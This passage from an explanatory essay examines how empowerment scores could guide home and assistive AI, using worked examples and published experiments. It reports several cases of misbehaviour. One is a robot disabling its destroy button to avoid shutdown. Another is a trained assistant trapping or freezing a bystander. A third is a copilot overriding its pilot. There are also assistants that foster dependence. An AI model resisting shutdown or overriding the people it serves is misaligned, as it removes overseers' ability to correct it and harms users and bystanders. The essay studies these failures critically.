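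Habits are a particular problem when somebody else has imposed them. This is again an inference from the definitions. Suppose a relative disapproves of the person in the flat going out, and the person now goes out on one day in ten and calls on one day in thirty. DOOR's effective empowerment falls to 0.68 bits while LAMP's stays at 1 bit, so the assistant blocks the door, which makes the restriction physical. An assistant that used capacity would still count the door in full, so its score would not reflect the relative's pressure unless the model included what the relative does next. If the relative always brought the person back before the horizon ended, going out and staying in could lead to the same final state, and the door's capacity would be zero.

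Neither score is always the more cautious choice. An AI that maximises capacity keeps the emergency exit, but it may also give up a door the person uses every day for two doors whose codes they do not know.

### The assistant's behaviour is part of the channel

A person's actions often have their effect through the assistant, so the score depends on what the assistant will do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this explicit. They write the person's channel as

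p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where a is the person's action, b is the assistant's action at the same step, and π(b | s) is the probability that the assistant takes b in state s. P gives the probability of the next state s′ when both have acted, and the sum runs over everything the assistant might do. If the assistant acts unpredictably, it adds noise to the channel. If it responds reliably, it acts as an extra pair of hands. A spoken request becomes part of the next state, and the assistant can respond to it a step later.

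A person who cannot leave their bed or reach anything from it has 0 bits of empowerment when alone. If an assistant carries out any of eight requests, each with a different result, they have 3 bits. With two possible requests and an assistant that gets one in ten wrong, they have 0.53 bits, the same as with the unreliable light switch in the first section. An assistant that maximises this score has a reason to listen and to respond consistently. This is close to what Salge and Polani wanted from their robot, and it is a real gain in control for somebody who depends on help.

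However, the score does not distinguish between what people can do for themselves and what they can get by asking. Suppose a kitchen holds seven items, three of them in a low cupboard that the person can reach, and the assistant fetches any item on request. The person can end up with any one item or with nothing, so there are eight possible outcomes and the score is 3 bits. If the assistant moved everything to shelves too high for the person to reach, the score would still be 3 bits. If the move also made room for an eighth item, the score would rise to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, even though the person could no longer get any item without the assistant.

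Capacity also counts requests that the person does not know they can make. An assistant that responded differently to each of 500 commands would provide almost 9 bits of capacity even if it had told nobody what the commands were. Heitzig and Potham's own measure models what people believe about the robot. They show that a robot maximising this measure would generally commit in advance to a way of responding, so that people can plan around it, whereas a robot maximising capacity has no reason to do so.

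To reduce dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest forcing the system to assume that it may at some point start acting at random, or even start minimising people's power. In the kitchen example, if the assistant breaks down, the person with the low cupboard still has four outcomes, or 2 bits, while the person with the high shelves has 0 bits. An assistant that averages the score over working and broken days keeps the low cupboard if it expects to be broken on more than about 8% of days. Heitzig and Potham's own method of averaging penalises risk. In its simplest form, it takes −log₂ of the average of 2^(−score), and the assistant then keeps the low cupboard if the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 55, or about 2%. The remedy looks workable here only because the high shelves offer so little extra. If they offered a thousand items, the assistant would have to expect to fail far more often before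 it kept the low cupboard.

Dependence also affects whether people can switch the assistant off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot whose help gives a person more power than they would have without it. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the buttons too often or the person relies too much on its help. The result concerns their own measure of power, but the reasoning seems to apply to capacity, which also falls when the help stops.

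*Aging 4.0?*, a paper on the ethics of technology in eldercare, raises the same concern from the patient's side. People can, at least in theory, keep renegotiating their relations with each other, and the paper asks how far an older person can do this with a technical system. It warns that a system's autonomy may conflict with its users' autonomy. The paper takes empowerment in Salge and Polani's sense to mean a robot's control over its own world, which is only one of the three capacities in Salge and Polani's proposal. But the kitchen example shows that maximising the person's own capacity can also leave them able to do less alone.

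### Other people in the room

So far the flat has had one resident. When several people share a home, the designer has to decide whose actions are the input to the channel. Everyone else becomes part of the environment in which those actions take effect.

A staircase light with a switch at each end shows how empowerment depends on the way a model treats other people's actions. Flicking either switch reverses the light. If one person leaves their switch alone, the other has full control of the light and 1 bit of empowerment. If the first person flicks theirs at random at the same moment, the light is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the second person does, so the second person has 0 bits. Their individual scores add up to 2 bits if the model assumes for each person that the other does nothing, and to 0 if it assumes that the other acts at random. If the model treats them as a team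 with one joint set of actions, they have 1 bit between them.

Salge and colleagues summarise work by Philippe Capdepuy on agents that share a world and each maximise their own empowerment. In some situations all the agents end up with high empowerment, and in others one agent can gain only at another's expense. Capdepuy's agents acted for themselves, whereas an assistant that works for one of two people adds a third party, which may be stronger than either of them.

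Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested an assistant that learns by trial and error to maximise an estimate of one user's empowerment. They placed it in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, alongside the user and a bystander whom it ignores. Both people are simulated and follow a path-planning program to a goal square, in some worlds after collecting a key. They earn separate rewards and can stand on the goal square together, so their goals do not conflict. The assistant cannot see these goals.

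Yang and colleagues began with four hand-designed worlds. In the first, the assistant had a body and could push or pull the boxes next to it, and in the second it could only push them. In the third it had no body and could move any box, and in the fourth it could also freeze the bystander for four steps. In all four, the bystander had less empowerment and less reward than when the assistant acted at random. In the first world, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it never pulled the box back. In the fourth, it froze the bystander more and more often as training went on, probably because a frozen bystander cannot get in the user's way. Three related objectives (the variance of the user's final positions, their entropy and the number of reachable positions) had the same effect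 on the bystander.

The estimate behind these results is much narrower than capacity. The published procedure simulates each first action a person could take, then lets everyone, including the assistant, move at random up to the three-step horizon. It records only the square where the person ends up. The score is the mutual information between the first action and that square, with all first actions equally likely. In a long corridor where a person can step left, step right or stay put, three-step empowerment is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, but this procedure gives 0.33. Yang and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on effective empowerment, but random behaviour guarantees a lower bound only on capacity, because a person with fixed habits may generate less information than one who acts at random. And because the simulated assistant also moves at random after the present moment, the score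 doesn't reflect how the assistant would respond to the person later.

Yang and colleagues moved the keys and goals around in the first world to make 110 layouts, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. Because the walls, boxes and starting positions were the same every time, the test shows that this one hallway causes the same trouble whatever the people want, but it does not show that most hallways do.

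The revised version of the study also varies the layout of the 5 × 5 grids, which gives a better idea of how often the bystander is disempowered. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 43%, 56%, 31% and 27% of layouts in the four settings tested, hence the 27–56% range cited by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. Including assistants that infer the user's goal widens the range to 27–96%. Leaving the bystander out of the objective therefore seems harmful in itself, whether the assistant maximises options or pursues a goal. However, the program that generates the layouts starts the user in a confined spot with boxes alongside and leaves the bystander a clear route, so the user has a lot to gain and the bystander has something to lose. The percentages show that the problem can occur without a hand-built hallway, but they don't measure how common it would be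 in real homes, because the layouts are not a sample of ordinary rooms.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. Suppose the assistant closes off a passage ten more times than a random assistant would, and each closure reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If everything else it does differently restores at most 0.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 1.5 bits overall. The proof mostly adds up gains and losses, and does not predict which homes contain such passages or how often an assistant would learn to close them.

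### Counting everyone

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximise the sum, which Yang and colleagues call joint empowerment. They tried this in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's was significantly lower than with the original assistant. In one layout Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

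So the remedy protects the bystander but reduces the user's reward. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a fault, since an assistant that makes this trade to preserve other people's options may serve society better. There is also a practical reason to consider the people around the user. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots, as saying that patients will not regularly use a device unless it makes life much easier for their caregiver.

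A plain sum can still sacrifice one person to another. Suppose an assistant can give one resident a lamp with 16 levels and leave the other with no options at all, or give each of them a door they can open or leave shut. The sums are 4 + 0 = 4 bits and 1 + 1 = 2 bits, so the assistant chooses the lamp. Heitzig and Potham propose combining people's scores differently:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is each person's score, the sum runs over all the people, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the total favours those with little power. Heitzig and Potham derived the formula for their own measure of power, but it works for any score in bits. With ξ = 1, the lamp gives a total of −0.09 and the two doors give 0. Adding levels to the lamp brings its total closer to 0 but never all the way, so the two doors always have the higher total. In general, if one person falls from 1 bit to none,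 no gain to k other people who have 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 2, that holds for up to three other people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may look extreme and defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

Both ways of combining scores require a list of possible actions for everyone the assistant counts. Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant could know this for many bystanders. A gap in the list would have different effects under the two rules. Suppose the model leaves out speech, so a visitor who could open a door and make a voice call scores 1 bit instead of 2. Under the plain sum, the door is still worth 1 bit, so the assistant would protect the visitor's ability to open it as much as with the full list. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, the visitor would look worse off than they are, so the assistant would protect that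 ability more strongly. Under either rule, it would have no reason to protect the visitor's ability to make the call.

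## How far ahead the score looks

An action counts only if its effect shows within the horizon of n steps. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a small room can score as much as an agent in an open field. Suppose the room is three squares by three and the agent stands in the middle. In one step, either agent can move to any of four neighbouring squares or stay put, so both score log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. With a horizon of five steps, the agent in the room can reach 9 squares (3.17 bits) and the agent in the field can reach 61 (5.93 bits).

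The horizon can also determine which of the two arrangements of the flat scores higher. The scores below are for the model that records the lamp only as on or off. Changing the lamp takes one step, making the call takes two, and opening the door takes three.

| Horizon | LAMP | DOOR | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit | 0 bits | LAMP |
| 2 steps | 1 bit | 1 bit | Tie |
| 3 or 4 steps | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | DOOR |
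| 5 steps or more | 1 bit | 2 bits | DOOR |

LAMP always has two outcomes. In DOOR, one step is too short to do anything, two steps allow the call, and three allow either the call or the door, which makes three outcomes including doing neither (log₂ 3 = 1.58). Doing both takes five steps. The designer also decides how long a step lasts, so "five steps" could mean five seconds or five weeks.

A short horizon therefore favours capacities that act at once. Suppose that after 300 days of evening classes the person in the flat could take any of four jobs. At any horizon under 300 days the classes add 0 bits, so an assistant would cancel them to make room for a bedside lamp. A tenants' association that needs a year to win a repair also adds nothing to the score if the assistant looks only a month ahead. The score leaves out slow harms too, so a medicine that ruins the person's health in five years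 does not lower it at a horizon of four years.

### Why a longer horizon is no simple cure

Looking further ahead helps most when the model still tracks the person's location after they go outside. Suppose the town is an open grid of squares, and the model records which square the person is on. Opening the door takes three steps, and three more bring 25 squares within reach. At a horizon of six steps, DOOR then scores at least log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits, compared with 4 bits for the lamp with 16 levels. At 20 steps, DOOR scores at least 9.26 bits, while the lamp still scores 4. The designer doesn't have to tell the assistant that streets matter more than brightness, but does have to include the streets in the model and divide them into squares.

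If the horizon is long enough, however, the differences in score between situations disappear. Salge and colleagues show this in the ten-by-ten maze, where differences between the five-step scores guided the agent. With 100 steps the agent can reach every cell from every other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Very detailed sensors have the same effect. If the agent could sense every action it had taken, each of the 5ⁿ possible sequences of n actions would count as a separate result, and all cells would again score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who know and can do everything, see no structure in the world, and have to act through figures with limited powers.

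In the flat, suppose the person in LAMP can drag the furniture away from the door and the phone in ten steps, and the person in DOOR can free the lamp's stuck switch in ten. With 16 steps, either of them can reach all eight combinations of lamp, door and call, so both arrangements score 3 bits. Having to move furniture for ten steps before going out doesn't lower the score, so an assistant with that horizon has no reason to keep the door clear.

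More generally, in a deterministic world where waiting changes nothing, if an agent can get from state X to state Y and back, it can eventually reach the same states from either, so the two score the same at a long enough horizon. Scores then differ only because of changes the agent cannot undo. An assistant with a very long horizon would guard against such changes, which has some value, but it would be indifferent to delay and inconvenience.

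A moderate horizon may be enough in a world that is much the same throughout. In the maze, high-scoring cells also tend to be close to all the others, so the agent can learn something about the whole maze from a local score. Salge and colleagues report that this relationship fails in the world with the pushable box when the box lies beyond the horizon, and that nobody knows in general when it holds. It seems unlikely to hold for human lives, since years at school look very different from the years they prepare people for.

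### A softer horizon

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2014), in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, doubt that any single horizon n would suit a whole game, because different parts of it need different horizons. They suggest that human players examine the next few moves exactly and have a hazier idea of what follows. Their "soft-horizon empowerment" imitates this with two horizons, n and m.

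The program lists the possible openings of n steps and extends each with every possible continuation of m steps. It then computes the capacity of the channel from these longer sequences to the state after n + m steps. Next, it works out where each opening tends to lead by averaging over the continuations:

p(s | a) = (1/M) Σ p(s | a, b)

Here, a is an opening, b is one of its M continuations, and s is the state after n + m steps. The program groups openings whose likely futures overlap and treats each group as a strategy. From each group it keeps the opening whose continuations contribute most to the capacity, which is a rough forecast of the options the player will have afterwards. The designer sets the number of groups.

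Anthony and colleagues tried this on a simplified version of the puzzle game Sokoban with the goal removed. The player can push boxes but not pull them. In the first test, a box blocks a doorway, n is 4, and the program keeps two of the 256 possible openings. In about 95% of the results with m = 3, the player either pushed the box to one side to clear the doorway or pushed it into the doorway. In 93% of the results with m = 5, the player instead stood next to the box and left it alone. From there it could still push the box either way, which was worth 5.25 bits (38 outcomes), compared with 4.95 bits (31 outcomes) after clearing the doorway.

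The second test had three boxes trapped in small side rooms. An opening of 14 steps allows 268 million sequences, which lead to only 229 different states, and just 13 of the sequences fully retrieve a box. The program kept four openings, with m = 5. Over 100 runs, it retrieved the three boxes 81%, 43% and 69% of the time. The player could not get the box with the lowest figure through the doorway in 14 steps, so the horizon mattered here too. Still, it is impressive that the program found such rare sequences without being given a goal.

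Anthony and colleagues also used a version of Pac-Man without pills or points, in which three ghosts hunt the player through a maze. With m = 0, increasing n from 1 to 4 did not help the player survive longer, but each increase in m did. The second horizon, m, makes a future in which a ghost has caught the player score badly, because nothing the player does afterwards has any effect. Without it, that future counts the same as any other. The player learned nothing about danger as such, and often kept one ghost directly behind it because a ghost in that position moves predictably.

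Anthony and colleagues equate m = 0 with ordinary empowerment. This seems a little unfair, because the original agents compared the scores of the states they could move to, so they already looked beyond their next move. The result still shows that counting a plan's outcomes is a bad way to choose the plan.

The soft horizon replaces one number with two, and the second matters as much as the first did. In the blocked doorway test, looking two steps further ahead made the player leave the door blocked instead of clearing it. In another test, the player starts on top of a wall between two rooms and can drop into either but cannot climb back. With n and m both set to 2, it always dropped into a room, even though staying on the wall led to a state with the same empowerment (3.17 bits) and kept both rooms available.

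*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) lists the horizon and the equal treatment of all states as separate problems with empowerment. Anthony's earlier work with Polani and Nehaniv treats them as closely related, because reaching one state can be more advantageous than reaching another, and looking further ahead can reveal this. Looking further ahead can reveal the advantage of a street or a qualification, because each opens up later options, but it does not help with anything people enjoy for its own sake.

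### The last state or the whole course of events

So far, the score has counted only the state at the horizon, which *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives as a common form of empowerment. One drawback is that it ignores differences that disappear before the horizon. If the horizon is midnight and the person is always in bed by then, a day with friends and a day alone may lead to the same final state, in which case being able to choose between them is worth 0 bits.

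Scoring the whole trajectory, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, would count such a day, but it would also count every change of the lamp. With 16 levels and one change per step, there are 16ⁿ different trajectories over n steps, so the lamp is worth 4n bits instead of 4, or 20 bits over five steps.

When the score counts whole trajectories, even the lamp that is only on or off scores higher than DOOR. Over five steps the lamp has 2⁵ = 32 trajectories, or 5 bits. Suppose that in DOOR the door stays open once the person has opened it, and that the person finishes one task before starting another. If the person only opens the door, it can open at step 3, 4 or 5. If they only make the call, it can end at step 2, 3, 4 or 5. They can also do both in either order, which takes all five steps, or do neither. That makes 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10 trajectories, or 3.32 bits. With the same horizon and the same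 description of the lamp, DOOR scored 2 bits and the lamp 1 bit when only the final state counted.

A person can repeat a quick action many times before the horizon, and every repetition adds to the count. A longer horizon makes this worse, because each extra step doubles the number of trajectories for LAMP, while the number for DOOR grows much more slowly. A designer who wants to protect both slow capacities and passing experiences would have to decide which moments of the trajectory to record.

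### Plans that respond to events

The original definition of empowerment uses a fixed sequence of actions. Salge and colleagues call this open-loop empowerment and contrast it with a closed-loop version, in which later actions can depend on what the agent has observed.

Suppose the flat has two exits, and each day one of them, chosen at random, is jammed. The person can see which one after the first step, but the model records only whether they end up outside. With a fixed plan, the person has to choose an exit in advance and fails to get out half the time, so the capacity is only 0.32 bits, as with the relative who is home on half of days. If the person can look before choosing, they can go out or stay in with certainty, and the capacity is 1 bit.

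The gap grows with the length of the project. If a plan has ten such forks, a fixed sequence succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and the channel capacity falls to about 0.0005 bits, while a person who can respond at each fork still has 1 bit. Training for a profession or running a campaign involves many more than ten forks. Lengthening the horizon therefore does little to protect slow capacities if the model assumes that people carry out fixed plans.

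Responsive actions need a different measure, because they also carry information in the other direction. Someone who raises the blinds whenever the sun comes out leaves a record that reveals a lot about the weather, yet has no influence on it. Directed information counts only influence that runs from actions to later readings:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₁…Sₜ₋₁)

The sum has one term for each of the n steps, which measures the information that the actions so far add about the newest reading, beyond what the earlier readings provide. For the person with the blinds, every term is zero. Philippe Capdepuy used this quantity to define empowerment with feedback, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from his version because it is more general.

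In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that accounting for feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would make the computation much harder. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025), Tiomkin, Salge and Polani argue that open-loop empowerment is not robust to random disturbances where an agent has to manoeuvre carefully. They define process empowerment, a variant that takes feedback into account, and derive equations for computing it numerically.

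If the score assumes that the person responds to what they see, and the model represents what they can see, hiding the jammed exit would lower the score from 1 bit to 0.32. This gives the assistant a reason to keep the person informed. Choosing between fixed and responsive plans also seems less arbitrary than choosing n, because people do respond to events.

### Discounting

Discounting avoids a sharp cut-off by giving later effects less weight. Each further step multiplies the weight by a factor γ between 0 and 1. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a discounted objective, for example.

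One simple way to apply discounting to the flat is to average the scores for all horizons, giving horizon n the weight (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹. With the lamp recorded as on or off, LAMP scores 1 bit for any γ. DOOR scores γ + 0.58γ² + 0.42γ⁴, because its score rises by 1 bit at two steps, 0.58 at three and 0.42 at five. The two scores are equal when γ is about 0.66, which corresponds to an average horizon of about three steps. The assistant chooses LAMP below that value and DOOR above it, so the designer's choice of γ still decides whether the person can go out, even though the cut-off is now gradual.

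The discount factor γ strongly affects how much weight the score gives to capacities that take a long time to acquire. If γ is 0.99 per day, a qualification that takes three years counts about 1/60,000 as much as an equal capacity available today. If γ is 0.9994, it counts about half as much. Choosing between these values therefore changes how much the score values education, though few designers would see the choice that way.

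### Options kept for later

Using an option often means giving up others. Someone who spends money on a restaurant meal can no longer spend it on anything else. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment at every moment therefore has a reason to make the restaurant available, and then a reason to discourage the person from eating there. *The Geometry of Empowerment* describes how a policy that maximises empowerment moves to a central state from which it can execute different skills. The agent scores highly for being in that state even if it never executes any of them.

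Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) defends a long horizon against this kind of worry. A commenter on the essay argues that people at some point want to commit to a decision even if it means giving up control, as tourists do when they board a submarine and environmentalists do when they have themselves tied to a tree. The same commenter cites an experiment by Du and colleagues in which software helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the weight on empowerment was too high, the software overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft has more options in the air than on the ground.

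Cannell replies that hovering is best only in a short game. If fuel is limited and life continues for years after landing, an assistant that looked far enough ahead would land. He makes a similar point about a test by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which an assistant helped another agent in a maze. With a short planning horizon, the assistant blocked the agent from entering a tunnel where it would have had few options. With a longer horizon, the assistant stepped aside and let the agent reach a large reward at the far end.

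Scoring only a later state works well for commitments that end. On a ten-step submarine trip, the passenger has almost no control at step five but all the usual options at step twenty, so an assistant that scores only step twenty does not penalise the trip. Some lasting commitments also score well. A borrower who could walk away from a debt might not get the loan, so signing a binding contract can raise the borrower's long-run empowerment, provided that the model includes the lender's response.

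But people also make vows, raise children and give away fortunes, and they often value these commitments partly for closing off other options. A vow would mean little if the person could drop it without consequence. If a commitment brings no compensating options, a longer horizon only adds years in which the person has less freedom, so the assistant opposes the commitment more strongly.

### Whether long-term empowerment is close to what people want

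Cannell's larger claim is that an AI does not need a detailed model of human values, because in the long run almost any values recommend gaining health, wealth, knowledge and influence first. He expresses this as a limit in the comments:

plan(Σ βᵗP(wₜ)) ≈ plan(Σ βᵗV(wₜ)) as β → 1

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is what the person values, P is the person's power, and β is the discount factor. "Plan" is the course of action that maximises the sum. Cannell claims that, for a wide class of values, the best plan for gaining power and the best plan for satisfying the person's values converge as the discounting weakens.

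Another commenter objects that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, whereas an AI that maximised empowerment would have them accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell had argued that fun, curiosity and social status largely derive from empowerment, which helped our ancestors survive. The commenter answers that even if people evolved a taste for fun because it was useful, they now want fun for its own sake.

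Cannell agrees that empowerment always favours the long term, and proposes combining it with learned human values for the short term, which he thinks are easier to model. He regards most supposed sacrifices of empowerment as conversions from one kind to another. The submarine trip, for example, turns money into knowledge and a story to tell friends. One of his few exceptions is an expensive meal eaten alone. The commenter who brought up the submarine trip doubts that anyone can easily say where the short term ends, since an early cut-off would make the assistant short-sighted and a late one would stop people from ever spending their money.

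The objection holds even if the plans do converge, as a savings example (not from the exchange) shows. Suppose a person's savings double every year and the person cares only about what they spend. Over ten years, the best plan is to save for nine and spend everything in the tenth. An assistant that maximises the person's wealth would also save for the first nine years, or for the first 99 if the horizon were 100 years. The longer the horizon, the more alike the two plans look. But under the assistant's plan the person never spends anything, and so gets nothing they care about.

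Pain raises the same difficulty, even though it involves no saving or spending. If a chronic pain leaves everything a person can do and perceive unchanged, removing it adds 0 bits of empowerment at any horizon. An assistant maximising empowerment would even withhold a painkiller that made the person slightly drowsy. Combining empowerment with learned values, as Cannell suggests, could fix this, but the assistant would then need to know what people want, and empowerment was meant to replace that knowledge, at least for everyday life. The claim is much more convincing about the means people need over decades than about what they want to do with those means.

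Even if Cannell is right about the long run, his claim is about power in the ordinary sense, and a designer would still have to choose states and actions to measure it. Cannell notes that plain channel capacity counts a fortune in cryptocurrency as yours if some string of keystrokes would unlock it, much as it counted the door whose code the person had never learned.

In the full model of the flat, with 16 lamp levels, the door and the call, the person can reach all 64 combinations in six or more steps if the furniture blocks nothing. This gives a score of 6 bits. A permanent lamp failure leaves four combinations, or 2 bits, while a permanent phone failure leaves 32, or 5 bits. An assistant that can prevent only one of these failures therefore prevents the lamp failure, however far ahead it looks. If the designer records the lamp only as on or off, either failure lowers the score by 1 bit.

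Cannell could answer that a realistic model would include what a phone call leads to, such as an ambulance or a visit, and that over the years these consequences would far outweigh the lamp's. The street outweighed the lamp for the same reason, and to that extent a long horizon does make the result less sensitive to how finely the designer describes the lamp. But flicking a lamp also has consequences, such as warming the air and shifting the dust. If the model included every consequence of every action, each sequence of actions would eventually leave its own trace and all situations would get the same score, so the designer would still have to decide which consequences to leave out.

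## How working assistants have made these choices

An assistant would need a full model of how the world responds to a person, and a search over every way the person might act, to compute that person's capacity exactly. Researchers therefore usually compute something easier, such as the number of different states in which random simulations end. This substitute is also a modelling choice, and it can change which of two situations ranks higher even when the states, actions and horizon stay the same.

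### Counting where a person ends up

Du and colleagues built two assistants in 2020. The first works in a grid of squares, where heavy blocks trap a simulated person in a corner or in the centre. The person heads straight for a goal square, and the assistant can move the blocks but is not told which square that is. The state is the positions of the person and the blocks, and the model lets the person step onto any free neighbouring square. To score a situation, the assistant runs 1,000 random simulations of a fixed number of steps and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final states.

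If only the person moves in these simulations and the sample is large enough to find every outcome, the result is the exact capacity, by the counting rule for deterministic worlds. If the simulated assistant also moves blocks, the score partly measures the assistant's influence, because the count includes the blocks' positions.

Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals for each starting position. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps in those trials.

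| Assistant | Person trapped in corner | Person trapped in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
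| Counts final states | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Measures the variance of final states | 99%, 8.8 steps | 100%, 6.7 steps |

The assistant that inferred the person's goal failed when it put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block until the trial ended, so the assistant learned nothing new. The assistant that counted final states never failed, but in the centre the person needed 2.5 times as many steps as with an assistant that knew the goal. The task suited the score well because every goal was a square and the score counted squares.

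The last row of the table shows a substitute that Du and colleagues designed for continuous worlds, where counting distinct final positions is pointless because hardly any two are identical. It simulates random behaviour and measures the variance of the final states, which is their average squared distance from the mean. They call it a coarse proxy and chose it for speed.

Variance depends more on how far apart the outcomes are than on how many there are. Suppose a person in a ten-metre corridor can end up only at one end or the other, with equal probability. The variance is 25 square metres, and the capacity is 1 bit. If the person can instead stop at any of 11 points one metre apart, again with equal probability, the capacity rises to 3.46 bits but the variance falls to 10 square metres. An assistant that maximised variance would prefer the corridor with two stopping places.

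The choice of coordinates can also change what the assistant does. In the flat with the lamp and the door, suppose the designer scores each arrangement by adding the variances of the lamp, the door and the call, recording the door and the call as 0 or 1 and treating all outcomes of an arrangement as equally likely. If the lamp's levels run from 0 to 15, LAMP scores 21.25 and DOOR scores 0.5, so the assistant blocks the front door. If the designer instead records brightness as a fraction between 0 and 1, LAMP scores 0.09 and DOOR still scores 0.5, so the assistant clears the door. Capacity is the same in both cases, at 4 bits for LAMP and 2 for DOOR.

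Random events also increase variance, whether or not the person can influence them. Du and colleagues state that their proxy assumes noise is low and the same everywhere.

### Sharing the controls

The second assistant, which used this proxy, was a copilot in *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot's state contains the craft's position, speed, tilt, rotation and contact with the ground, along with the pilot's last 20 inputs. The pilot and copilot have the same six thruster settings. The empowerment score is the variance of the craft's final positions across ten random flights simulated from the current state.

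The copilot's main reward was for landing at the goal, which it could not observe. Du and colleagues added the variance, their measure of empowerment, as a bonus with a weight of 0.001. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and chose the one that gave the most landings. A home assistant would have no such record of successes to use in setting the weight. The right weight also depends on the units of distance, because variance does.

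Du and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. A pilot that fired the wrong thruster 30% of the time landed 31% of flights with the bonus and 9% without it. For a pilot that usually repeated its previous action, the bonus made almost no difference (37% with it, 38% without).

After 25 practice games, twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed 33% of flights with the bonus and 17% without it. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.6). They also reported more control over the craft with that copilot (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Several participants said the craft was steadier but responded less to their left and right thrusters.

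The success rate at a hard game doubled, which is a substantial effect and early evidence that an empowerment-like bonus can help real people. However, the bonus measured how controllable the craft was, not who controlled it. In any given state, a copilot that ignored its pilot would have collected the same bonus as one that obeyed. This helps explain why weighting the bonus too heavily made the copilot take over and hover.

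### Choice without a simulator

Both of these assistants needed a simulator for trying out random behaviour. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn from watching alone. It helps another program, which they call the leader, and estimates how much choice the leader has in one of three ways. The first is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps, and the second is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps. The third is the entropy of the leader's next action, which covers only one step and assumes that different actions lead to different states.

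All three measures use the leader's usual behaviour, as effective empowerment does. The second, entropy, is mutual information without the subtracted term, H(Sₙ | A), which is zero in a deterministic world. In a world with randomness, the entropy measure counts random outcomes as if the leader had chosen them. For example, a door that locks and unlocks itself at random can add up to 1 bit of entropy to the leader's future without giving the leader any more control. Franzmeyer and colleagues conditioned on the assistant's own actions, because otherwise the assistant could raise the score just by moving about unpredictably. Randomness from other sources still counts towards the score.

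The one-step measure is the furthest from measuring control. It gives 2.32 bits to a leader who hesitates equally between five moves and 0 to one who knows exactly where to go.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the three measures on one small grid with a leader that moved at random, using a horizon of three steps for the first two. All three measures gave high values in open areas and the lowest in a dead end, and the one-step measure depended more on the immediate surroundings. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because almost any measure of free space will give similar results in an empty deterministic grid. In one of their tests, the assistant has to stand on a switch to keep a door open for the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that, across three kinds of environment, leaders did about as well with these assistants as with assistants trained to cooperate on the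 leader's own reward, and sometimes better.

### Learning what counts as a state

The assistants above relied on states that a designer had listed or could easily count. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced a method in 2024 that also works from images, called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It maximises effective empowerment, because an assistant can observe what a person does but has no data on what the person would do under some better plan. The objective is the average of

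Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that step, s⁺ is a later state, and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over all steps, so the assistant has a reason to act now in ways that give the person more influence later.

The later state s⁺ lies a random number of steps ahead. The program moves one step forward, stops there with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise repeats the process. With γ = 0.9, the average distance is ten steps, and about half of the draws stop within seven. The score therefore combines several horizons, and it is never higher than the average of the scores at the separate horizons, because s⁺ comes without a record of how far ahead it lies.

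Each term measures how much information a single action gives about the future. A capacity that takes several actions to use can still count if the person acts with purpose. For example, opening the front door of the flat takes three steps. The first step towards it gives a good deal of information if the person usually goes on to open the door, but very little if they wander about.

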